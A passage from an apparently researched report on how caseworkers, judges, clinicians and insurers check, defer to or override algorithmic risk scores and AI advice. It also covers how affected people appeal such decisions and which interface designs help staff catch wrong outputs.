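The better judges apparently made better use of information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer other defendants. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial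 Decisions* (2024), a summary by the US research organisation that circulated the paper, shows a drop of up to about 12 percentage points.

Judges might accept more missed court dates in order to prevent violent crime, in which case the study would be measuring them against the wrong goal. Angelova and colleagues checked this by looking at missed court dates, new arrests and new violent arrests separately, and got similar results. The law in that city also allows bail judges to consider only these risks. The same method would not work as well for child-welfare workers or employment advisers, who have several legitimate aims.

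However, the results depend on the extrapolation. Without using the random assignment of judges, the share who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Most agencies do not assign cases to staff at random, so their records of overrides and outcomes would not settle the question either. Even with random assignment, the estimates for single judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so the court could not simply let the best six judges override and tell the other 56 to follow the recommendation.

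Hotline workers coped well with wrong scores while most judges made sound ones worse, but the two studies tested different abilities. In Allegheny County, the wrong scores were missing information that the workers could still see. The judges mostly had an algorithm that worked as designed, and their own impressions added little to it. An override is most likely to help when it rests on evidence that the system lacks or has misread, as the best judges' overrides seem to have done. The hotline workers might also do worse than a correctly calculated score, but nobody has tested them in the way the judges were tested.

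### Who gains from overrides

Overrides can also help some groups more than others. Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier work by Albright, which found that the gap between the jailing rates of black and white defendants grew in courts that had adopted risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black, so a low score helped black defendants less than white ones.

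Supporters of these scores had expected them to reduce the number of people in jail. According to Fogliato and colleagues, research on courts that used them, including work by Stevenson and Doleac, suggests that this rarely happened, largely because judges differed so much in how closely they followed the scores. Two defendants whom an algorithm would treat alike can get quite different outcomes if only one has a judge who follows it.

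In Allegheny County, human decisions kept a racial gap from widening:

| Who chose the calls to investigate | Calls involving Black children | Other calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Workers did not override the tool more readily for one group than for the other. The gap stayed smaller because they considered things other than the score, such as what the caller said. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the decisions were more accurate, and the study cannot show which families the tool alone would have been right to visit. But the study is evidence that human discretion does not always make an automated system less equal, although the bail research might suggest that it does.

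### From bad advice to a patient's health

Most records don't show what happened after the decision. The exception is the pair of studies in Kenyan clinics, which follow a language model's advice through to the patient. Clinicians there kept 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations (42%) out of the final record. Allegheny's workers rejected wrong flags at roughly the same rate, although the tasks have little in common.

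The 67 harmful treatments in the final records may overstate the model's influence, because a clinician who was already planning such a treatment would have recorded it without the model's advice. Only a comparison with clinicians working without the model could show how many of the 67 it caused.

The model's good advice also matters. Sebin and Sebin report that an existing risk to the patient disappeared completely in 118 of the 1,469 visits (8.0%). That is more than the 67 visits in which harmful advice reached the record, but subtracting one number from the other would not give a net benefit, because missing a case of meningitis would outweigh many corrected doses of paracetamol.

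The later trial compared outcomes directly by randomly assigning groups of its 9,691 patients to care with or without the tool. Treatment failure did not differ significantly between the two arms, and the investigators did not attribute any serious adverse event to the tool. This is evidence that the tool did not cause a large amount of harm overall. Clinicians and patients may have caught some bad advice later, many of the recommendations may have been less dangerous than the reviewers feared, or benefits and harms may have cancelled out.

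A trial of this size could still miss a smaller harm. Harmful advice reached the record in about 4.6% of the earlier visits. If one in ten of those led to a treatment failure, the failure rate would rise by about 0.46 percentage points, or 460 extra failures per 100,000 visits. If 5% of treatments fail without the tool and half of the patients were in each arm of the trial, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.9 points in either direction, and more because the trial assigned patients in groups rather than individually.

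## What staff say about following and challenging outputs

Override records show how often staff depart from an output, but not what they were thinking. To find out, researchers have interviewed caseworkers and clinicians, watched them work and recorded their meetings. Few of these staff said they deferred to a machine. Some followed outputs they believed were wrong, but they tended to blame their managers or the law rather than their own trust in the software.

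### Staff who rarely defer

Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools, one in the United States and two in the UK. Snow asked how they used the tool and what they would do in three realistic cases. Nine combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, five ignored it, and only one deferred to it. (Two people fitted two categories.)

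The sample is small, and staff at two of the four sites were not yet using the tool in their everyday work, so their answers were hypothetical. One practitioner also said that managers had told staff not to base decisions solely on the tool, and staff who had heard that instruction would be unlikely to tell an interviewer that they ignored it.

Eiermann and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using verbatim transcripts. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child-welfare workers meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It filmed 52 meetings and managed to save 41 of the recordings. Teams with access to the score were supposed to discuss a report first, then look at the score before making a final decision.

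When a score matched what the team already thought, workers welcomed it and moved on. Nobody in the transcripts questioned such a score, so a mistake shared by the team and the tool would have gone unnoticed. Workers found mid-range scores useless, such as a 12 that one called "a very neutral number", because they had to either investigate a report or close it.

Workers paid most attention to scores that surprised them, but usually to argue that the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history or a parent's drinking, or did not account for the circumstances. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Some of this criticism was fair, since the tool used nothing from the current report. But workers also expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, and the tool did not use those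 either.

Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the tool's scores and the teams' decisions. Even if the teams had ignored the tool, a useful score should often match competent workers' judgment of which children are at risk. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the tool used a family's past to predict removal over two years, while the team had to decide whether one allegation justified a visit.

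The Colorado teams clearly did not defer to the score, but that doesn't mean they checked it well. Explaining away a surprising score protects the team's first decision whether or not that decision was right. Workers who dismiss such scores may also miss useful information. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment with hundreds of social workers, who consulted a similar score in at least 73% of decisions. Children fared better when workers had access to it.

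### Uneven blame

Staff seem willing to disagree with outputs, yet they sometimes let a doubtful one stand. Researchers and staff have suggested eight conditions that might explain this. There is at least indirect evidence that four of them change behaviour: uneven blame, extra steps, time pressure and inexperience. The evidence for the other four (missing reasons, lack of feedback, poor training and belief in the machine's neutrality) comes mainly from what staff say.

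Blame is uneven when workers are held personally responsible for a wrong override but can defend a wrong agreement by pointing to the system. Suppose a hotline worker expects 20 times as much trouble for closing a call about a child who is later hurt as for sending someone on a needless visit. She minimises her own expected trouble by overriding a warning only when she thinks the chance of danger is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. If her agency considers wrongly closing a call only five times as bad as a needless visit, it would want her to override whenever the chance is below 1 in 6, or about 17%. She will therefore follow the warning whenever she puts the chance between 5% and 17%, against both her own judgement and the agency's interests.

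The fieldwork fits this pattern. In both of the Colorado cases where a high score changed the decision, the team became more cautious. In one, workers saw a score of 16 and reconsidered injuries they could not rule out as abuse. Eiermann and colleagues report that in the larger trial, workers who could see the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The only person who deferred in Snow's interviews deferred to a warning, and Snow found nobody who would drop a case against their own judgement because of a low score.

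Staff under this kind of pressure are probably better at catching scores that are too low than scores that are too high. This is roughly what happened with the faulty scores in Allegheny County, although workers there could also use other information.

### NarxCare and the fear of prosecution

Doctors who use NarxCare, the opioid-risk score, face a similar imbalance. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports that 52 of the 54 US prescription-monitoring programmes have adopted it. Its maker, Bamboo Health, says its tools should never replace a physician's decision, according to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. Yet a nurse practitioner in Indiana reportedly told a patient in severe pain, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

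WIRED's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes Kathryn, a graduate student in Michigan who went to hospital in July 2020 with severe pain from endometriosis. On her fourth day, a staff member mentioned high scores in her chart and told her she would get no more opioids. Her gynaecologist then stopped treating her, citing a NarxCare report. Kathryn eventually found that vets had prescribed opioids and sedatives for her two dogs under her name, which probably explained the scores. The company behind NarxCare said that pets' prescriptions very rarely raise a patient's score. Asking Kathryn about the prescriptions might have cleared up the mistake.

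Doctors have reason to be wary of prescribing when a patient's risk score is high. WIRED reports that they can face prosecution if they prescribe more than their peers or to patients whom a system rates as high risk. In Michigan, police and federal agents raided the office of Lesly Pompy, a pain specialist, in 2016 because of his prescribing patterns. He lost his licence and faced criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him of all of them, KFF Health News reported. An older review, *An inevitable wave of prescription drug monitoring programs*, notes that prescribers see more legal risk in giving too much pain medication than too little.

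The fear is well documented. *Healthcare provider knowledge, beliefs, and attitudes regarding opioids for chronic non-cancer pain*, a systematic review, includes five studies, with 70 providers in total, which found that worry about regulators or liability made providers less willing to prescribe opioids. But this worry applies to any opioid prescription, so a doctor who had it might have refused Kathryn even without seeing a score.

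It is therefore unclear how much the score adds. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* says that nobody has clinically evaluated NarxCare's overdose score. The US Food and Drug Administration has not settled the matter either. It cited procedural grounds when it rejected a 2023 petition to take the software off the market, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*.

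### Forms, approvals and monthly reviews

Overriding an output often takes extra work. If the hotline worker also had to write a justification, and disliked doing so half as much as causing a needless visit, she would override only when she thought the chance of danger was below about 2.4%, instead of 5%.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, about five years after the county began using its screening tool. Staff had to write an explanation whenever they overrode a mandatory flag. The tool's designers meant this to encourage reflection, but staff found it tedious.

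They also knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode these flags. Nobody had told them of a limit, but they felt they had exceeded one in some months. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some call screeners and supervisors admitted that they sometimes followed the score against their own judgement.

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (2024) states that call screeners "always maintain the discretion" to weigh the score alongside other information. Both accounts can be true, because staff may have a formal right to disagree and still feel that using it often would get them into trouble. Overrides were not rare in the tool's first years, despite any such pressure. The staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. Later override records could confirm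 or refute this.

A medical trial offers some evidence on whether paperwork and monitoring change behaviour. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* covered 22,616 patients with acute pain who had not been taking opioids. Clinicians in the control group prescribed opioids to 4.2% of patients, compared with 3.6% when they had to justify the prescription, though that difference could be due to chance. The rate was 2.6% when clinicians received comparisons with their peers, and 1.9% when they had both.

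If overrides work the same way, Allegheny's monthly reviews may discourage staff more than its forms do. But the clinicians in the trial were departing from a guideline rather than rejecting a score. Duan, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Opioid and Naloxone Prescribing Following Insertion of Prompts*, also found that opioid prescribing fell after electronic prompts added a step for 6,515 clinicians in California. Their study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

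### Time and workload

Checking an output takes time that busy staff may not have. In the medical fieldwork, radiologists looking for lung cancer had to zoom in on each area the software had marked, change the contrast and compare older scans to check an output properly. In the pathology experiment, a countdown on the screen made experts rely somewhat more on the model.

A heavy workload can also lead staff to go against the output. One Allegheny supervisor closed a case with a score of 13 partly to avoid burdening the caseworkers who would have had to investigate it. A call screener thought that always following the tool would require at least 50% more caseworkers. Busy staff may prefer whichever decision creates less work. In a benefits office where accepting a flag takes one click and disputing it takes three phone calls, that preference would usually lead them to accept it.

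Records from homelessness services in St. Louis also suggest that practical limits affect overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) found that when places opened up in a type of housing support, caseworkers shifted their overrides towards it. The paper's model assumes that overrides are easier and attract less scrutiny when places are free. A simpler explanation is that caseworkers cannot send a family to a programme that is full. The researchers inferred the baseline rule from the records, so caseworkers may not have been overriding a recommendation on a screen.

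### Inexperience and loss of skill

Staff who have always worked with a tool may never learn to decide without it, and experienced staff may lose the skill if they stop practising. Either would make wrong outputs harder to recognise. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers on a child-abuse hotline made decisions closer to the algorithm's scores than senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced.

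This compares different groups of people, so it does not show that anyone lost a skill. Newer workers may have been less confident, or more worried about their managers. They may also have been right to follow the score. Snow found no link between experience and how people used a tool, but 13 interviews could easily miss one.

High staff turnover would make the problem worse. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a two-year study of a Wisconsin child-welfare agency where most case managers left within their first two years. An agency like this could soon have few people who remember working without its tools.

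### Conditions that staff report

Staff find it hard to dispute a number that comes without reasons. Allegheny's tool displayed only a score or a mandatory message, and the county told workers little about how the tool worked, to stop them from manipulating it. One call screener compared using it to "religious faith". A supervisor said a score had dropped from 14 to 7 when she reran the tool with no apparent change in the information.

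Workers tried to reverse-engineer the tool by removing a relative, running the score again and comparing the results. They correctly worked out that repeated reports raised the score. But they also believed that more people in a case meant a higher score, when having more children lowered it. A worker who rejected a high score because the family had many children would have been wrong about what had raised it.

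People may also ignore an output when it comes without reasons. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. Each department had an AI tool that gave no explanation for its results. Only the radiologists diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the results, while the others mostly disregarded them. The lung specialists made up for the lack of explanation by investigating the marked areas themselves. One of them accepted two of three unexpected marks and rejected the third.

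The radiologists could ignore a result and move on, whereas Allegheny's staff had to justify rejecting a mandatory flag. When people cannot tell why a system produced an output, they may choose whichever option they have to explain less. If so, unexplained outputs are a cause of over-reliance in some workplaces and of algorithm aversion in others.

A lack of feedback can have similarly mixed effects. Allegheny staff said that when they reported a doubtful score, they often got an explanation of why the score was right, and some gave up reporting. Snow spoke to two people who used the same tool and knew its data were out of date. One felt managers had ignored her complaints, and she stopped relying on the tool. The other helped with a pilot to improve the data and kept using it. Staff also cannot tell whether their overrides are any good unless they know how cases turned out.

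Poor training is a common complaint, but the evidence that it makes people defer is weak. The Colorado workers had three hours of compulsory training and some admitted they had not read the materials, yet they seldom changed their minds. In Snow's interviews, people who understood a tool poorly tended to ignore it. Some wrongly thought it could not take account of written case notes. Training might therefore make these people trust the tool more. Training did not fully protect the Pakistani physicians from flawed advice.

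Some staff may follow outputs because they think a machine is neutral. Companies encourage this belief. A NarxCare (2019) product sheet, for example, promises "objective insights" into potential drug misuse. Some of the people Snow interviewed hoped a tool would help them notice their own biases. But several Allegheny workers thought their tool gave higher scores to poor families and families from racial minorities, and the Colorado teams had many criticisms of theirs. Of the eight conditions, this one has the least support in the fieldwork.

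### Changing the inputs

Staff who cannot easily reject an output sometimes change the information that produces it. The Wisconsin agency had to use an algorithm called CANS, which turns a questionnaire about a foster child into a recommended level of care and a payment for the foster parents. Saxena and Guha observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff there. Caseworkers said they raised children's scores to get foster parents higher payments, often to keep a good foster home from giving up a child. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to do this without attracting attention.

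Staff made other changes to correct for something the algorithm left out. One child became severely depressed every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop working to care for them. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. They also lowered some children's scores when residential centres were full, and placed those children in homes that were not equipped to look after them.

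Like the Polish employment advisers' workarounds, these changes are unrecorded overrides. They also leave false information in a child's file, which could mislead the next caseworker or distort a later model trained on the data. An investigator might then find what looks like a technical fault but was caused by staff working around an earlier fault.

### What people say and what they do

People may describe themselves as more independent than they are. The one person in Snow's study who deferred to the tool had said earlier in the interview that a tool's flags would not guide her decision, however many there were. Snow then described a case in which the participant had met a child and had no concerns, but the tool had given the child five flags. The participant said she would investigate immediately. Snow suggests that she may have been avoiding risk rather than trusting the tool. The airline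 pilots who shut down an engine after a false fire warning also acted in a way that contradicted what they later wrote.

Staff could also exaggerate the pressure on them, since blaming a manager for a bad decision is more comfortable than admitting they did not check. Interviews miss people who have left. Saxena and Guha concentrated on experienced staff because they knew the systems better, so their study provides less evidence about newcomers, who might be most likely to defer.

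Watching people at work avoids some of these problems, but it can change how they behave. The Colorado workers knew that researchers would study their recordings. Eiermann and colleagues doubt that this made the workers censor themselves much, because they chatted freely about their personal lives. But workers who know they are on camera may still take more care to give reasons for disagreeing with a score.

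Computer records, by contrast, show what staff did but not why. All of the radiologists opened the AI results after making their own assessment, so a click log would have shown that everyone used the tool, although most disregarded it. A log would also make an Allegheny supervisor who gave in to a flag look as if she agreed with it. In an interview she can explain that she was thinking of the monthly meeting, but 13 interviews cannot show how many families received a visit for that reason.

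## Why the people affected seldom challenge a decision

Someone who loses a benefit or a treatment has more reason to question an output than a caseworker does, so an appeal can serve as a second check after the operator's. Appeals work only if people know that a system was used, can learn the reasons for the decision, and have the means to contest it. If operators miss 400 wrong outputs and 1% of the people affected appeal successfully, 396 wrong outcomes remain.

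### Appeals against health insurers

The best figures come from American health insurance, although they cover all denials, whether or not software played a part. Many insurers require patients to get approval before a treatment. In 2024, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older and disabled people, denied 4.1 million requests for approval in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by the health research organisation KFF. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused to pay about 85 million bills from doctors and hospitals in their networks for people who buy their own insurance through the government website HealthCare.gov.

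| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, requests for treatment, 2024 | 11.5% | 81% |
| Traditional Medicare, requests for treatment, 2022 | 6.4% | 29% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, bills after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | Just over a third |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This figure covers fewer insurers than the earlier 81% and leaves out urgent requests, so it is not evidence of a fall. The rate was 47% in private plans under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in HealthCare.gov plans. Medicare Advantage insurers may overturn more denials because they must send any denial they uphold to an independent reviewer, which gives them a reason to examine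 appeals more carefully.

Many denials are not worth contesting. In the HealthCare.gov data, a quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, such as a duplicate bill, and only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary. Many people also don't know their rights. In a 2023 survey by KFF, only 40% of insured adults believed they could take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

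An appeal may not be worth the effort, even with a good case. If a patient has a 40% chance of overturning a $350 bill and the appeal takes ten hours, she gains $140 on average, or $14 an hour.

### Cigna and UnitedHealth

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, uses software called PxDx to check the diagnosis on a claim against a list of the tests and treatments the company accepts for it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

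Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the people denied. He got a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and he knew nothing about PxDx. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although documenting one would hardly be possible without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

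Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would not have been appealed. A former Cigna executive, who had not worked on PxDx, told ProPublica that it made financial sense for an insurer to "deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal".

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which gives both sides' positions in a California lawsuit, the company says that PxDx speeds up approvals, that doctors review the codes and the coverage policy before they sign a denial, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. Many of the denials may also have been correct under the patients' plans, but a doctor who spent a second or two on each case could not have known which ones were.

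UnitedHealth's nH Predict system compares a patient with about six million earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

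Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, also reports that in 2023 UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth aimed to keep patients' stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is consistent with the families' allegations, but other policy changes could have contributed to it.

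Neither lawsuit has established the facts, and neither is due for trial before late 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the UnitedHealth plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent other patients. In the Cigna case, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes a deadline of 29 October for the same request.

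The surviving claims are also narrower than a reader of the headlines would expect. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs argue that the company promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and then broke that promise. They could therefore win without showing that any prediction was wrong.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People often quote an error rate of 90% for nH Predict. As Potter explains, the number comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed and that roughly 90% of those who appealed won.

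Suppose a company issued 10,000 denials, 20 patients appealed and 18 of them won. The reversal rate would be 90%, but the error rate across all the denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. It would be 0.18% if those 18 were the only patients wrongly denied, and 99.98% if all 9,980 who didn't appeal also had good cases. It could also be 10%, if 18 of 1,000 wrongly denied patients appealed and two of the other 9,000 did.

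People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate on appeal higher than the error rate among all denials. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and their cases could be strong too. A reviewer could find out how the two rates compare by examining a random sample of unappealed denials.

The figures set a minimum for the share of denials that do not fully stand. In Medicare Advantage, patients got about 9% of all denials in 2024 at least partly overturned. Some of those denials may still have been reasonable when the insurer made them. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal, in which case the first mistake was the doctor's.

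### Care hours in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care the state would fund for people with disabilities. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to eat, dress and move, had 56 hours a week, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). The state then replaced the nurses' judgement with an algorithm. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who sued over it, writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. People with conditions such as cerebral palsy lost between 20% and 50% of their hours, which would leave someone who had 56 hours with between 28 and 45.

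The state said that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism and that the new assessment was more objective, as Lecher reported in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). Beneficiaries replied that there was little evidence of favouritism.

Their complaints did not lead the state to find the errors in the software. A woman whose hours fell could tell an official that her condition had not improved, but she could not know whether the program had handled her diagnosis correctly. In January 2017 seven people sued to stop what *Seven Individuals With Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight Against Secretive Medicaid Home Care Cuts* (Legal Aid of Arkansas, 2017) called a "secret computer algorithm". Only litigation revealed the errors that, by Hoffmann's account, affected more than 19% of beneficiaries, or about 1,500 people.

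If about 4,000 people faced cuts, most of the cuts probably came from the formula working as the state intended. De Liban also discovered during the case that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Better code would have helped those 1,500 people, but officials still would not have known how the formula would affect the rest.

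In May 2018, a judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the state had not given adequate public notice (Associated Press, 2018). The ruling did not settle how many hours of care anyone needed. De Liban's *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, which covers 2019 to 2023, reports that the replacement found 30% of people ineligible for any care. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although his team had told the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. The state paid $460,000 to settle a lawsuit and agreed to change its procedures (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000*, 2023).

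Missouri instead published its proposed formula in late 2018, as Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* describes. Publishing a formula lets a patient group point out a missing condition before anyone loses care.

### Presuming that the computer worked

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly, which made the Post Office's prosecutions easier. Prosecutors must still prove guilt, but they can rely on a computer's records without first showing that the system is reliable. The defendant has to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution must prove that there was none.

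Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought that the requirement was becoming impractical as systems grew more complex, and that most computer errors were either obvious or due to wrong data. Parliament agreed, and the repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon.

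A system that handles most accounts correctly can still have an intermittent bug. If a fault creates a false shortfall in one branch account out of 10,000, the other 9,999 make the system look reliable. The postmaster with the shortfall needs error logs to show that the system caused it, but the Post Office and its supplier hold them. Without the logs, she may not know what to ask for, and a court may refuse a vague request as a fishing expedition.

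From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption, which was still in force when the consultation closed. If the old rule returned and prosecutors had to prove the reliability of every system, a shoplifting trial might need an expert on the shop's tills. A narrower rule could require proof only when the computer's own calculation is the main evidence that a crime took place, as it was in many Horizon cases.

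### Trade secrets

Companies that sell these systems often treat the formula as a trade secret, so a person may learn the output without learning how the software produced it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the sentence of a man whose judge had seen his COMPAS risk score before sentencing him. The developer would not disclose how the program weighed its factors. The court allowed the use of the score, partly because the defendant could check the information that went into it, but required a warning to judges about the secrecy. Under that ruling, a defendant can point out that the program has the wrong age for him, but he cannot show that it gives age too much weight.

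Developers have some good reasons for secrecy. A competitor could copy a published formula, and applicants might learn which answers raise their score. Courts can partly address these concerns with protective orders, which let lawyers and experts examine confidential material without making it public. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) set one up in the Cigna case, and the company has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Van Terheyden had no such access when he disputed his $350 bill.

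A lawsuit does not always give plaintiffs access to the software either. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and how it rewarded staff who used the tool. But the company does not have to hand over the data, rules and source code. The judge excluded these as irrelevant, not as trade secrets, because the claims concern who made the decisions. The case could therefore end without anyone outside the company learning how accurate the predictions are.

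### The case for limiting appeals

Appeals cost money regardless of who wins. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way, with a nurse and a doctor, could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars. If patients had appealed all 85 million HealthCare.gov denials and each review had cost $200, the total would have been $17 billion, which customers would probably have paid through higher premiums.

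Many of those appeals would have failed. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, says that the vast majority of denials result from incorrect, incomplete or duplicate claims, or from treatments that are unproven, unsafe or not covered by the plan (quoted in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*). AHIP has an interest in saying so, but the high share of denials for administrative reasons in the federal data partly supports its claim. In traditional Medicare, about 71% of appeals in 2022 did not overturn the denial.

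Weak appeals also delay strong ones. If an office receives 1,500 cases a month but can decide only 1,000, the queue grows by 500 a month, and a patient who urgently needs rehabilitation waits behind people disputing duplicate bills. Continuing a benefit during an appeal protects people like those in Arkansas, but it also rewards anyone who appeals only to postpone a justified cut.

These are good reasons for deadlines and a quick first check to remove duplicates, but weaker reasons for a fee or a minimum sum, which would exclude people who couldn't afford the fee or had lost too little. A $500 minimum would have stopped van Terheyden's appeal, although he was right. It would also shut out everyone else wrongly refused a vitamin D test under the same rule, so the insurer might never learn that the rule was wrong. Where software applies one rule to thousands of small claims, an insurer could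 save most of the cost by letting one successful appeal reopen all similar denials.

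## What has been tried to make checking work

An appeal comes after the decision, when the damage may already have happened. Most remedies are meant to help operators catch wrong outputs earlier, but many tests of these remedies measure only how many errors operators catch, not how many correct outputs they reject.

### Making people think first

Some software makes people think about a case before they can rely on its output, an approach psychologists call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right for 75% of the meals, offered suggestions with reasons. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. Others first had to choose an ingredient themselves, wait 30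 seconds, or click a button.

| Condition | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. People with no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. A rough estimate from the averages is that when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% without them. Extra mistakes of this kind would explain why catching more of the AI's errors did not raise overall accuracy.

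Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The three designs did about equally well, so deciding first had no clear advantage over waiting. People tended to do worse on wrong suggestions when they liked and trusted the design more, which is a reason not to choose software based on staff preference.

People who decide before seeing an automated system's advice can still abandon a right answer when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after feedback that was right and fell by 4.8 points after feedback that was wrong (9.6 points among students).

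A deployer could avoid this by never showing the operator the system's output. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. But the deployer would have to pay staff to judge every case from scratch, and would need a rule for cases where the two judgements disagree.

### Explanations that people can check

Designers add explanations to a system's advice in the hope that operators will notice bad reasoning. But Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong.

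Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) got a slightly better result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations therefore improved accuracy by making people less likely to reject correct advice, and there was no sign that they helped anyone spot an error.

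Overall, participants rejected about two correct outputs for every wrong one. The four groups were right 62% to 67% of the time, and each would have done better by accepting every AI output.

Explanations seem to help more when people can easily check them. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. Suppose a benefits system flags undeclared income. A caseworker can compare two numbers in seconds if the system shows her the payslip beside the claim, but she has nothing to compare if it only tells her that "income pattern" contributed 40% of the risk score.

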